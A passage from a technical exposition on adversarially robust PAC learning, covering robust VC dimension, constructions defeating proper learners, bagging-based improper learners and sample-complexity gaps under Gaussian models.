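Any d + 2 examples have linearly dependent vectors u₁, …, u_{d+2}, so there are numbers a₁, …, a_{d+2}, not all zero, with Σ aᵢuᵢ = 0. We can reverse all their signs if necessary so that Σ aᵢ ≥ 0. Suppose some halfspace has no robust loss where aᵢ is positive and has robust loss where aᵢ is negative. Multiplying each example's inequality by aᵢ and adding them up gives 0 > t·Σ aᵢ, which is impossible because the right side is at least zero. So no halfspace produces this pattern, and no set of d + 2 examples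 can be shattered. The only property of the attack that the proof uses is that t has the same value at every example.

An attack can also lower the dimension, as in an example from Montasser and colleagues. Let H contain every possible predictor on an infinite set of inputs, and let the adversary move any input anywhere. The ordinary VC dimension of H is infinite. But the adversary can make any predictor that uses both labels err on every example, so only the two constant predictors ever avoid a loss. The robust loss class therefore contains three functions and has VC dimension 1. In the realizable setting, all examples have the same label, so the learner needs only one example to choose the right constant.

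This gain has little value. If the two labels are equally common, the best robust risk in H is 1/2. If we remove the two constants from H, the dimension drops to 0 and any proper learner matches the best predictor in the class, but only because every remaining predictor has robust loss 1 everywhere.

### A private mistake for every bit string

The opposite case uses m inputs x₁, …, x_m with disjoint perturbation sets. The class of Montasser and colleagues contains one predictor h_b for each string b of m bits. For each i where the i-th bit of b is 1, h_b outputs −1 at a single point in the perturbation set of x_i, and it outputs +1 everywhere else. We call these −1 points the *private points* of h_b because no two predictors share one. None of them is one of the inputs.

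With m = 2 we can place the construction on the real line. Let x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, and let the adversary move each input by up to 1. The class has four predictors:

| Predictor | Private points | Labels given to 0 and 10 | Robust loss at (0, +1) | Robust loss at (10, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | +1, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | 0.1 | +1, +1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 10.1 | +1, +1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | 0.2 and 10.2 | +1, +1 | 1 | 1 |

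The third column is the same in every row, so clean examples at 0 and 10 cannot distinguish the predictors. The last two columns contain all four loss patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. The same holds for any m, because h_b has robust loss 1 at exactly the inputs that b marks.

The VC dimension of the class itself stays at 1 however large m is. Two of the four labellings needed to shatter a pair of points label the first point −1, so at least two predictors must output −1 there. In this class at most one predictor outputs −1 at any point, so no pair can be shattered. This is why h₁₁ needs its own point, 0.2. If it reused 0.1 and 10.1, the four predictors would shatter those two points.

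### Maximal complexity at every sample size

A class of VC dimension 1 can label n inputs in at most n + 1 ways, so by the bound given earlier, the Rademacher complexity of its clean 0-1 losses is at most ½·√(2·log(n + 1)/n). For 10,000 examples this is 0.021, whatever the distribution. A finer argument removes the logarithm and gives a bound proportional to 1/√n. On samples from x₁, …, x_m with label +1, the complexity is 0 because all the predictors agree on those points.

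On a sample of n different inputs from the construction, the robust losses can match every pattern of signs, so the adversarial complexity is 1/2, the largest possible value for losses between 0 and 1.

With finitely many inputs, a growing sample eventually repeats them and the complexity starts to fall. A continuous version avoids this. Let the clean inputs be uniform on the segment from 0 to 1 of the horizontal axis, all with label +1, and let the adversary move a point straight up by at most 1. Assign each finite set F of numbers between 0 and 1 its own height between 0 and 1, which is possible because there are no more such sets than real numbers in that interval. The predictor h_F outputs −1 at that height above each number in F and +1 everywhere else.

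At most one predictor answers −1 at any point, so the VC dimension is again 1. The training inputs are distinct with probability 1, and every subset of them is one of the sets F. Therefore, on one fixed distribution, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is 1/2 for every n, while the clean complexity is 0.

Uniform convergence fails here by the largest possible margin. If F consists of the training inputs, h_F has an average robust loss of 1 on the sample. But F is finite, so a new input lies in it with probability 0, and the robust risk of h_F is 0. This failure does not prevent robust learning, because every predictor in the class has robust risk 0 and a learner may return any of them.

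It does harm once we add predictors with the opposite defect. For each F, give g_F a height that no other predictor uses, and let it output −1 at that height above every number *outside* F. The VC dimension is still 1. If F consists of the training inputs, g_F has zero robust loss on the sample but a robust risk of 1. RERM may return g_F at any sample size, even though the class also contains predictors with zero robust risk.

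Another proper learner would still succeed on this distribution by ignoring the data and returning the predictor whose F is empty, which outputs +1 everywhere. A class on which every proper learner fails must not contain a predictor that is always safe to return.

### Defeating every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues remove the safe choice by restricting the bit strings. They fix a sample size n and build the first class on 3n inputs, but keep only the predictors whose strings contain exactly n ones. Each of these predictors is robust at 2n of the inputs and makes its own mistake near each of the other n. They then pick 2n of the 3n inputs at random and let D be uniform over them, all labeled +1.

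One predictor in the class makes mistakes only near the n inputs that D never produces, so it has zero robust risk and the problem is realizable. Every predictor in the class has zero clean risk, so an ordinary learner needs no examples.

A robust learner sees n examples, which cover at most half of the inputs that D can produce. Since it must return a member of the class, it must choose where to make n mistakes. A mistake near an input in the sample adds to the robust risk. A mistake near an unseen input also does if D can produce that input, which is true of at least half of the unseen inputs. The sample contains no information about which ones, so on average at least n/2 of the mistakes fall near inputs that D can produce. Each such input has probability 1/(2n), so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

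For n = 1 there are three inputs and three predictors, and each predictor makes one mistake. The distribution D produces two of the inputs, and the learner sees one of them. The learner does best to choose a predictor whose mistake is near one of the two inputs it hasn't seen. With probability 1/2, that input is the other one D produces, and the robust risk is 1/2. Otherwise the robust risk is 0, so the expected robust risk is 1/4.

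The average of 1/4 is over the random choice of D, so for at least one fixed D the learner's average robust risk is at least 1/4. For that D, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, since otherwise its average would be below 1/4.

RERM fails because it can only avoid mistakes near the inputs it has seen. Replacing the robust 0-1 loss with a smooth surrogate or adding a penalty does not help, because the learner must still return a member of the class. The predictor that answers +1 everywhere would be perfect, but its string contains no ones, so it is outside the class and only an improper learner can output it.

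So far the class depends on n. To obtain one class that works for all n, Montasser and colleagues give each n its own block of 3n inputs, with all perturbation sets disjoint, and take the union of the resulting classes. A predictor from one block answers −1 at the inputs of every other block, so the learner gains nothing by choosing it on those blocks.

The union still has VC dimension 1. Only one predictor outputs −1 at a private point, so a private point cannot belong to a shattered pair. A pair of inputs cannot be shattered either, because two inputs in the same block always receive the same label, and no predictor outputs +1 at two inputs from different blocks.

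For every n, the union contains a block on which any given proper learner fails with n examples. So no finite sample size lets a proper learner succeed on all distributions, even if the required accuracy and confidence are modest. Clean learning on these blocks takes a single example, which identifies the right block.

The theorem rules out only a sample size that works for every distribution, because the bad distribution may depend on n. If we fix a distribution over 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs in one block, about 24,400 examples will include all 2,000 with probability 99%. Only one predictor then has zero robust loss on the sample, and RERM returns it.

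The result also applies only to proper learners. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, even improper learners failed because the sample did not determine the correct labels. Here every label is +1, and the learner fails only because it must choose from a class in which every hypothesis makes mistakes somewhere.

### How many private points an attack can reach

The construction needs many points in each perturbation set. Half of all bit strings mark any given input, so shattering m inputs takes 2^(m−1) private points in each set, or 524,288 when m = 20. Defeating proper learners also takes many private points, with 245,157 in each set for 8 examples and more than 10⁸⁰⁰ for 1,000 examples.

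If the adversary has at most k options for each input, a counting argument limits the damage. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gives it in a few lines. Suppose the robust loss class shatters m examples. Their perturbation sets contain at most km points altogether, and the labels a predictor gives to those points determine all its robust losses on the examples. If H has VC dimension d, it can label km points in at most (ekm/d)ᵈ ways, so

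2ᵐ ≤ (ekm/d)ᵈ.

The left side grows exponentially in m and the right side only polynomially, so m cannot be large. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* concludes that m is at most of order d·log(dk). Taking the logarithm of both sides and dividing by d gives a slightly tighter bound. The ratio r = m/d must satisfy r ≤ log₂(ekr), which does not depend on d, so m is at most of order d·log k for k ≥ 2. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) states this tighter bound.

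For d = 10, the inequality allows at most 153 shattered examples with k = 1,000 options per input, and at most 260 with a million. The effect on Rademacher complexity is similarly mild. For d = 1 and 10,000 examples, having 1,000 options per input raises the bound from the 0.021 computed above to 0.028.

In 2018, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved a bound for RERM with a factor of k·log k. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues reduced the factor to roughly log k with an improper learner, but did not know whether a proper one could do as well. Montasser credits *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, the 2022 journal version of the paper by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, with showing that it could. In the realizable setting, a single run of RERM needs about d·log(k)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors.

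Proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the factor log k. In the construction with 3n inputs, fewer than 2³ⁿ bit strings mark any given input, so we can shrink each perturbation set to at most 2³ⁿ points without affecting the proof. A proper learner still needs more than n examples, and n is at least a third of log₂ k. Improper learners can avoid the factor.

A digital image has finitely many perturbations if the adversary must also output a digital image, but even log k can be large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. If the adversary may change each value by up to 8 levels, k can be as large as 17³⁰⁷², and the counting argument then gives an upper bound on the robust loss class's VC dimension of about 12,600 times that of H. This bound again depends on the input dimension, because log k is proportional to the number of pixel values.

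A similar factor appears in learning with *tolerance*, where the adversary may move inputs by up to r but the learner is compared only with predictors tested at the larger radius (1 + α)r. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* analyzes this problem using the bound for finite perturbation sets. Montasser reports that the number of examples in its result includes the term d·p·log(1 + 1/α) for inputs with p coordinates. With p = 3,072 and α = 0.1, the factor multiplying d is about 7,400.

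### Whether realistic classes behave this way

Predictors that err at isolated points look artificial, and ignoring very small regions might exclude them. *Probabilistic robustness* therefore counts a loss only if more than a share ρ of randomly drawn perturbations of an input lead to a wrong answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, analyses a version of the construction in which small private regions replace the private points. The loss class has VC dimension at least m when ρ = 0, but the dimension drops to 1 once ρ passes a small threshold.

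This works for that particular class, but for any ρ below 1 fixed in advance, it fails on a modified class. In the modified class, all predictors also answer −1 on a common region that takes up exactly a share ρ of each perturbation set. The common region alone never causes a loss, but adding a private region, however small, pushes the share above ρ, so the bit strings again determine the losses. The VC dimension of the class remains 1, because all predictors agree on the common region.

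Private regions need not be tiny when the inputs have many coordinates. Comparing volumes shows that a ball of radius ε in p dimensions contains at least 2ᵖ points that are all at least ε/2 apart. Each can be the centre of a private region of radius just under ε/4. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, there is room to shatter more than 700 inputs with private regions almost a quarter as wide as the perturbation sets. High-dimensional geometry therefore does not rule out such classes, but this is no evidence that trained networks resemble them.

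*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for proper learning. A predictor's *margin region* is the set of inputs whose predicted label the adversary can change. The predictor has robust loss 1 on an example if it misclassifies the example or if the input lies in its margin region. If H and the collection of its predictors' margin regions both have finite VC dimension, then so do the sets of examples with robust loss 1, and a proper learner succeeds even in the agnostic setting. The counterexample violates the second requirement because its predictors' margin regions shatter x₁, …, x_m.

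*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* conjectures that most natural classes and perturbation sets meet this condition. Halfspaces under norm-bounded attacks have a robust loss class of finite dimension, so RERM learns them. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any specific neural network architecture, perhaps with bounded weights, shows a gap between proper and improper learning.

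## Learning robustly by majority vote when uniform convergence fails

A learner can learn the private-point class robustly if it may return a majority vote of several members of the class, but not if it must return a single member. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly by majority vote, although their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the dimension. Two preprints, by Montasser in August 2026 and by Hanneke and Shaeiri in September 2026, removed the exponential growth.

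The theorem now reads as follows. Take any class H of finite VC dimension d and any perturbation map U. Some improper learner then comes within ε of the lowest robust risk in H, with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution, given a number of examples of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

Both preprints prove the realizable rate, but only Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the agnostic rate, since Montasser's agnostic bound has extra logarithmic factors. Up to constants, these rates match those for clean learning, so no guarantee that covers every U can improve on them.

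The theorem uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, so each perturbed point keeps the label of the clean input. It assumes that the learner knows H and U and has unlimited computing power, along with some technical conditions that ensure the risks are well defined. The perturbation sets may be infinite and may differ between inputs. Some pairs of H and U may need far fewer examples, as in the earlier case where H contains every predictor and the adversary can move any input anywhere.

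### Four votes on a small class

The private-point class for samples of size two uses six inputs x₁, …, x₆, all labelled +1, with disjoint perturbation sets. It has 15 predictors, one for each pair of inputs. The predictor hᵢⱼ outputs −1 at one private point near xᵢ and one near xⱼ, and +1 everywhere else. Let D be uniform over x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Then h₅₆ has robust risk 0.

Suppose the training sample is x₁ and x₂. Many predictors have zero robust loss on it, so RERM needs a tie-breaking rule. We have it choose a predictor whose two mistakes are near the lowest-numbered inputs missing from the data it is given, and we run it on all four subsets of the sample.

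| Subset | Predictor returned | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| empty | h₁₂ | 1/2 |
| x₁ | h₂₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂ | h₁₃ | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | h₃₄ | 1/2 |

Each of the four predictors fails on half of the inputs from D. But each private point belongs to only one predictor, so at least three of the four output +1 at every point. Their majority vote therefore outputs +1 everywhere and has robust risk 0, although no member of the class does.

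Three of the four predictors make a mistake somewhere near x₃, but at three different points. If the adversary could choose a new point for each predictor, it would succeed against 3/4 of them. It has to choose one point for the whole vote, and no point near x₃ fools more than 1/4 of them. In symbols, with h drawn at random from the four predictors,

E over h of [ max over z in U(x₃) of loss(h(z), +1) ] = 3/4, but

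max over z in U(x₃) of [ E over h of loss(h(z), +1) ] = 1/4.

The majority vote is wrong somewhere near an input only if at least half of the predictors are wrong at the same perturbation of that input, which means the maximum over perturbations of the fraction of wrong predictors is at least 1/2. Averaging each predictor's maximum error instead can give a larger number, because the predictors may fail at different perturbations. The vote can therefore be robust even when the individual predictors are not.

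Voting can still fail on a sample this small. Under another tie-breaking rule, RERM might return h₃₄ from all four subsets, so the vote would also be h₃₄. Adding x₃ to the sample prevents this, because RERM cannot return h₃₄ from the half of the subsets that contain x₃. If we count ties as +1, the vote is then right everywhere.

The effect is most extreme for the predictors g_F on the segment, each of which is wrong at a different height. When trained on a subset A of the sample, RERM may return g_A, which has robust risk 1. Two training inputs have four subsets, which give four such predictors. At most one of them is wrong at any point, so their majority vote has robust risk 0.

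### From boosting to bagging

Montasser and colleagues built their vote by *boosting*, which combines weak predictors by repeatedly giving more weight to the points that earlier predictors got wrong. For the realizable case, their learner works in four steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the sample of a fixed size, of order d. This gives a finite collection of predictors.
2. List all points in the perturbation sets of the training inputs, with their labels. There may be infinitely many, but it is enough to keep one from each group of points on which the same predictors in the collection err.
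3. For any weighting of the points kept, find a predictor in the collection with weighted error below 1/3. One always exists, because of order d points drawn from the weighting can identify such a predictor by ordinary PAC learning, and RERM gets all those points right if it trains on the examples they came from.
4. Boost these predictors until at least 5/9 of them are right at every point kept. Their majority vote then has no robust loss on the sample.

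To show that the vote also works on new inputs, Montasser and colleagues used *sample compression*. The vote depends only on the training examples in the subsets that boosting selected. If k examples are enough to reconstruct it, its robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(k·ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k).

There are at most nᵏ ways to pick k examples in order, and each gives a predictor that we can test on the n − k examples not used to build it. With k = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.019. This argument does not require uniform convergence of the robust loss over H.

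In their proof, k is of order d·d\*, where d\* is the *dual VC dimension*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the size of the largest set of predictors such that, however we divide the set into a first and a second group, some input receives +1 from every predictor in the first group and −1 from every predictor in the second. The dual VC dimension is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10, and some classes reach this limit. For halfspaces it is only of order d. The number of examples is of order d·d\*/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

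The 2022 paper *Adversarially Robust Learning* instead looked for the best learner for each pair of H and U. It extended the one-inclusion graph, a classical tool that joins two labellings of a sample if they differ at one point. From this extension it derived a learner that needs the fewest samples possible, up to constants. It also defined a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable under U, and proved that the 2019 boosting learner can be far from optimal.

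Nobody had yet shown that this dimension is small whenever the VC dimension is small. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser's 2023 thesis, still gave a sample size that is sometimes exponential in d. His 2026 preprint proves that the dimension is at most a constant times d, as the 2022 work conjectured.

The new learners use *bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. They train the same method on many random resamples of the data, then take a vote. Montasser draws each resample with replacement. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2 and call their version *binomial bagging*.

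| Learner | Examples, realizable setting | Calls to RERM, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting (Montasser and colleagues) | d·d\*/ε, up to logarithms | nᵈ |
| Bagging with replacement (Montasser) | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d\* + log(1/δ) |
| Binomial bagging over all subsets (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | 2ⁿ |

Montasser's proof shows in general why most RERMs are seldom wrong at the same perturbed point. Suppose we choose one perturbed point φ(x) for each input x before drawing any training data. RERM is right at φ(x) for every training input x, so if we judge predictors only at these points, it is an ordinary learner for a class of VC dimension at most d. Known results for such learners then bound the average, over inputs, of the squared share of RERMs that are wrong at φ(x). The bound is of order d/n and holds for every choice of φ, including the one that picks, for each x,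 the perturbed point where the largest share of RERMs are wrong. By contrast, the worst point for a single RERM depends on its training sample, so no φ chosen in advance can always pick it.

### Counting the mistakes on left-out examples

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable case uses a majority vote. Let S be a sample of n examples on which some member of H has zero robust loss. For each subset A of S, let h_A be the predictor that RERM returns from A. The vote outputs +1 at a point if at least half of the 2ⁿ predictors h_A do, and −1 otherwise.

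An example (xᵢ, yᵢ) is *hard* if the vote built from the other n − 1 examples is wrong at some point in U(xᵢ). For each hard example we fix one such point, zᵢ, as its *witness*. We claim that the number of hard examples, q, is at most 60d, whatever the sample size.

Half of all 2ⁿ subsets A omit a given hard example, and their predictors h_A are the ones that vote when we leave that example out. Since the vote is wrong at the witness zᵢ, at least half of these predictors are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ predictors. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at no fewer than q/4 witnesses.

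Let g be the share of subsets whose predictor is wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. No predictor is wrong at more than q witnesses, so

q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

Each h_A makes some pattern of mistakes on the witnesses. Because the witnesses are fixed points, H can produce only a limited number M of these patterns, and if q is at least d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives M ≤ (eq/d)ᵈ. Therefore at least 2ⁿ/(16M) different subsets A give the same pattern, with at least q/5 mistakes.

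But a subset that contains example i cannot lead to a mistake at zᵢ, since RERM returns a predictor that is right throughout U(xᵢ). All the subsets that produce this pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do. Comparing the two counts, we get

2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16·(eq/d)ᵈ.

For d ≥ 1 this inequality fails at q = 60d, where the left side is 4,096ᵈ and the right side is at most 2,610ᵈ. The left side grows faster than the right as q increases further, so q must be below 60d. If d = 0, all members of H are identical and there are no hard examples.

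The proof depends on fixing the witnesses before choosing A. If we had counted patterns of robust losses instead, M could have been as large as 2^q, and the inequality would not have ruled anything out.

If we draw n + 1 examples and leave one out at random, the majority vote built from the other n fails on the left-out example with probability at most 60d/(n + 1). This probability is the vote's expected robust risk. For d = 1, about 1,200 examples bring the bound down to 0.05.

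To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first t examples for each t from about n/4 to n − 1, and return the majority of these votes. If this majority is wrong at some perturbed point, at least half of the votes are wrong there too. Its robust risk is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of the votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that this average is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

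### Rademacher complexity at fixed points

Hanneke and Shaeiri mention another way to finish the proof, using ordinary Rademacher complexity instead of counting. Choose the subset A at random, and let σᵢ be +1 if A omits example i and −1 if A contains it. The σᵢ are independent fair signs, as in the definition of Rademacher complexity. Let eᵢ be 1 if h_A is wrong at the witness zᵢ and 0 if it is right.

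If A contains a hard example i, then eᵢ = 0. If A omits it, eᵢ = 1 with probability at least 1/2. The expected value of σᵢeᵢ is therefore at least 1/4, and so is its average over the q hard examples. Since h_A is a member of H, it cannot match the signs better than the best member does:

1/4 ≤ E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/q) Σᵢ σᵢ·1{h(zᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} ],

where 1{h(zᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} is 1 if h is wrong at zᵢ and 0 otherwise. The right side is the Rademacher complexity of the ordinary 0-1 losses on the points (zᵢ, yᵢ). By the bounds given earlier, it is at most ½·√(2d·log(eq/d)/q), which falls below 1/4 once q reaches 37d. There are therefore fewer than 37d hard examples, slightly better than the count above.

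This argument does not use adversarial Rademacher complexity. A small value guarantees that RERM learns, but learning is also possible when the complexity is large. For the predictors on the segment, it stays at 1/2 for every sample size, yet the majority vote succeeds with a few examples.

In some classes, a single member can replace a majority vote. The *projection number* of H is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of members of H, some member of H agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than a share 1/k of the collection dissents. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a class with finite projection number k has a proper robust learner that needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting.

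The private-point class with all its blocks has an infinite projection number. If all the predictors of a large block vote, all but a tiny share of them predict +1 at any private point, but every predictor in the class is wrong at some point of that block where the majority vote is right.

### When no predictor is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM may be wrong even near examples in the subset it was trained on. It still makes no more robust mistakes on that subset than any member of H, so the same comparison of omitted and retained examples works. For each example, consider the share of the predictors trained without it that are wrong at the worst point of U(x). Averaged over the sample, this share exceeds the lowest average robust loss in H by at most a term of order √(d/n).

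Taking a majority vote can double this figure. If a fifth of the examples have a worst share of 1/2 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.1, but a majority vote may have a robust loss of 0.2. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore set aside a third of the sample and use it to choose a threshold u. Their predictor outputs +1 if the share of +1 votes is at least u.

Some threshold always has a robust risk no greater than the expected worst share. If we draw the threshold u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on each example with probability equal to that example's worst share. The robust risk averaged over thresholds therefore equals the expected worst share, and at least one threshold does no worse than this average. Finding such a threshold takes few examples, because we only have to choose one number.

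With R\* for the lowest robust risk in H and B = (d + log(1/δ))/n, their final bound on the learner's robust risk is

R\* + C·(√(R\*·B) + B)

for some constant C. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 130,000 examples, B is about 0.0001. If R\* is 0.01, the excess is then about 0.0011·C, compared with 0.01·C from a bound of order √B.

### The number of RERM calls

A vote over all subsets is infeasible even for 100 examples, which have about 10³⁰ subsets. Sampling subsets at random works if the sampled vote approximates the full one at all perturbed points at once, and the dual VC dimension governs how many votes this takes. Montasser's learner calls RERM on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) times. The calls do not depend on one another, so the learner can run them in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

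Montasser also proved that, in general, a learner that has access to H only through RERM needs at least d\* calls, however many examples it has. For example, when d = 1, d\* can be 3, and two calls are then too few. In the class he uses for this case, each point that the adversary can use has a label b that all predictors output there, except at most one, which outputs −b.

Suppose RERM has returned f₁ and f₂. Consider a point u with label +1 and exception f₁, and a point v with label −1 and exception f₂.

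| Predictor | Output at u | Output at v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Target | +1 | −1 |

Both returned predictors give u and v the same label, so no combination of them can separate the two points. The target does separate them, but so many other predictors in the class fit the sample that RERM is unlikely to return it. The construction also scrambles the points at random, so the learner cannot tell which of the two is u. The adversary presents u when the true label is +1 and v when it is −1, so the learner is wrong about half the time.

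For larger d, each point can have up to 2ᵈ − 1 exceptional predictors, and d\* is 2^(d+1) − 1. Any learner that makes at most d\* − 1 calls has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some problem in the family. For d = 20, a learner may therefore need more than two million calls. Clean learning needs far fewer calls, since a majority vote of three ERMs trained on independent data achieves the optimal rate for any d.

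Montasser notes that d\* equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations, so the worst case may not be typical.

### When robust learning is too hard to compute

The theorem assumes the learner can run RERM. If it can do so efficiently and d\* is moderate, bagging is an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting. For neural networks, however, adversarial training has to substitute for RERM.

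The argument still works if the substitute is slightly imperfect. If a share ρ of the predictors trained on a hard example are wrong at its witness, the expected value of σᵢeᵢ is at least (1/2 − ρ)/2 instead of 1/4. With ρ = 0.1 this is 0.2, and the number of hard examples is still at most a constant times d. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would reduce *robust overfitting*, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training set but worsens robust generalization.

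For some problems, no efficient method can replace RERM, even though clean learning is trivial. We can build such a problem from a *pseudorandom function*, which is a function with a secret key. Even after seeing many of its values, no efficient algorithm can predict its values at new random inputs better than chance. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist.

Let each input consist of a random string a and one extra bit s. The label is the value of the pseudorandom function at a, and on clean data s equals the label. The adversary may flip s. A clean learner returns the predictor that outputs s, which has clean risk 0.

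There is also a predictor with robust risk 0, which computes the function from a and ignores s. With a key of k bits there are only 2ᵏ such predictors, so their VC dimension is at most k, and on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to learn robustly. But a predictor with robust risk well below 1/2 must correctly label most strings a whatever the value of s, so an efficient learner, proper or improper, that found one would break the pseudorandom function.

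Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn published a separation of this kind in 2018. In their task, a linear classifier is easy to learn from clean data, and few examples are enough to learn robustly. But they proved that no efficient *statistical query* algorithm, which receives only estimated averages over the distribution, not individual examples, can find a robust classifier. Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan later derived more hard tasks from cryptographic assumptions. In some of these tasks, robust classifiers exist but none of them runs efficiently.

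These separations concern particular families of distributions. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues asked more broadly whether a class that is efficiently learnable from clean data on *every* distribution is also efficiently learnable robustly. The example with the extra bit does not answer this question, because the class of pseudorandom functions would be hard to learn even without an adversary if s were random instead of a copy of the label.

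### Competing with a weaker benchmark

Learning with tolerance compares the learner with predictors tested at radius (1 + α)r, although the adversary moves inputs by at most r. This makes learning easier because the learned predictor can round each input to a grid point at most αr away before applying a member h of H. An input that the adversary has moved then ends up within (1 + α)r of where it started. The learner has to be robust only to the finitely many grid points in that ball, so the bounds for finite perturbation sets apply.

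The rounded predictor is usually outside H but close to a member of it. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that the number of examples such "almost proper" learners need grows roughly linearly with the VC dimension. Earlier guarantees of this kind for RERM itself needed further conditions on the shape of the perturbation sets.

The tolerant guarantee may be weak for the adversary of radius r. In the earlier threshold example with inputs at −1 and +1, the threshold at 0 has robust risk 0 for r = 0.8. With α = 0.5, the comparison radius is 1.2, at which every threshold has robust risk at least 1/2. A tolerant learner therefore meets its guarantee with a robust risk of 1/2 at radius 0.8, while the ordinary definition requires a risk close to 0.

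Bagging needs no tolerance, and its sample size does not depend on α or on the dimension of the input space, so tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples needed. Tolerance can still allow a simpler learner, such as the grid construction, which calls RERM only once. But it does not make proper learning possible in general. If we place the inputs of the private-point class so far apart that even their balls of radius (1 + α)r are disjoint, the right member of the class has zero robust error at the larger radius too, and every proper learner still has to guess which inputs to make mistakes on.

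## How much more data robustness needs on a fixed distribution

For every class of finite VC dimension, the distribution-free rates for clean and robust learning agree up to constants. These rates describe the hardest distribution for each task, and on an easier distribution the two tasks can need very different amounts of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a mixture of two Gaussians. One example is enough to learn an accurate predictor in this setting, while the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. The result holds for every learner, including improper ones, regardless of computing power.

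### One example in 10,000 dimensions

In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + σg. The learner doesn't know the vector θ, which has length √d, and g consists of d independent standard normal numbers. The noise level is σ = c·d^(1/4) for a constant c. For simple arithmetic, suppose every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and take d = 10,000 and c = 1/2, so that σ = 5. Someone who knows θ can then predict the label from a single coordinate with only 58% accuracy, but can predict it almost perfectly from all 10,000.

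The learner sees one example and uses w = y₁x₁ = θ + σg₁ as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ averages about ⟨w, θ⟩ ≈ d. Its standard deviation is σ times the length of w, or about σ·√(d(1 + σ²)). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

√d/(σ·√(1 + σ²)) ≈ √d/σ² = 1/c².

For c = 1/2 this is about 4, and the clean error is about 0.004%. It is this low even though 42% of the weights have the wrong sign, because the errors in the weights are independent of the noise in the new input and largely cancel over 10,000 coordinates.

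The noise in the weights does not cancel under attack, because an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ and the noise inflates this norm. With ‖w‖₁ at about 40,700, a radius of 0.25 removes the average margin of 10,000, although it is only a twentieth of the noise already present in each coordinate. If the weights were the true θ, the ℓ1 norm would be 10,000 and the adversary would need a radius of 1 to do the same.

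Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples reduces the noise in each weight from σ to σ/√n. While this noise dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8·d·σ/√n. For the average margin to stay positive, ε·0.8·σ/√n must be below 1, which means

n > 0.64·ε²σ² = 0.64·c²·ε²√d.

This is where the order ε²√d comes from. Getting the error down to 1% takes somewhat more examples than keeping the average margin positive, as these typical values for d = 10,000 and σ = 5 show:

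| Examples | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | below 0.0001% | 0.03% | about 70% |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | 0.4% |

With a million coordinates and the same c, one example still gives a clean error of about 0.003%, but getting the robust error at ε = 0.5 below 1% takes about 60 examples.

Schmidt and colleagues proved an upper bound of this order for every θ of length √d and every ε up to 1/4, but their constants are loose. Their bound requires 64·ε²√d examples when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that means 400 examples at a noise level of 0.31 or less, which is so low that the weights from a single example are already robust.

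### Why no learner can avoid the cost

Perhaps some cleverer learner could extract a robust predictor from one example. To rule this out, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random, with independent standard normal coordinates, so that its length is still close to √d. (For a θ known in advance, a learner would need no data at all.)

Given the sample, the best estimate of θ is

μ = n/(n + σ²) · (average of yᵢxᵢ).

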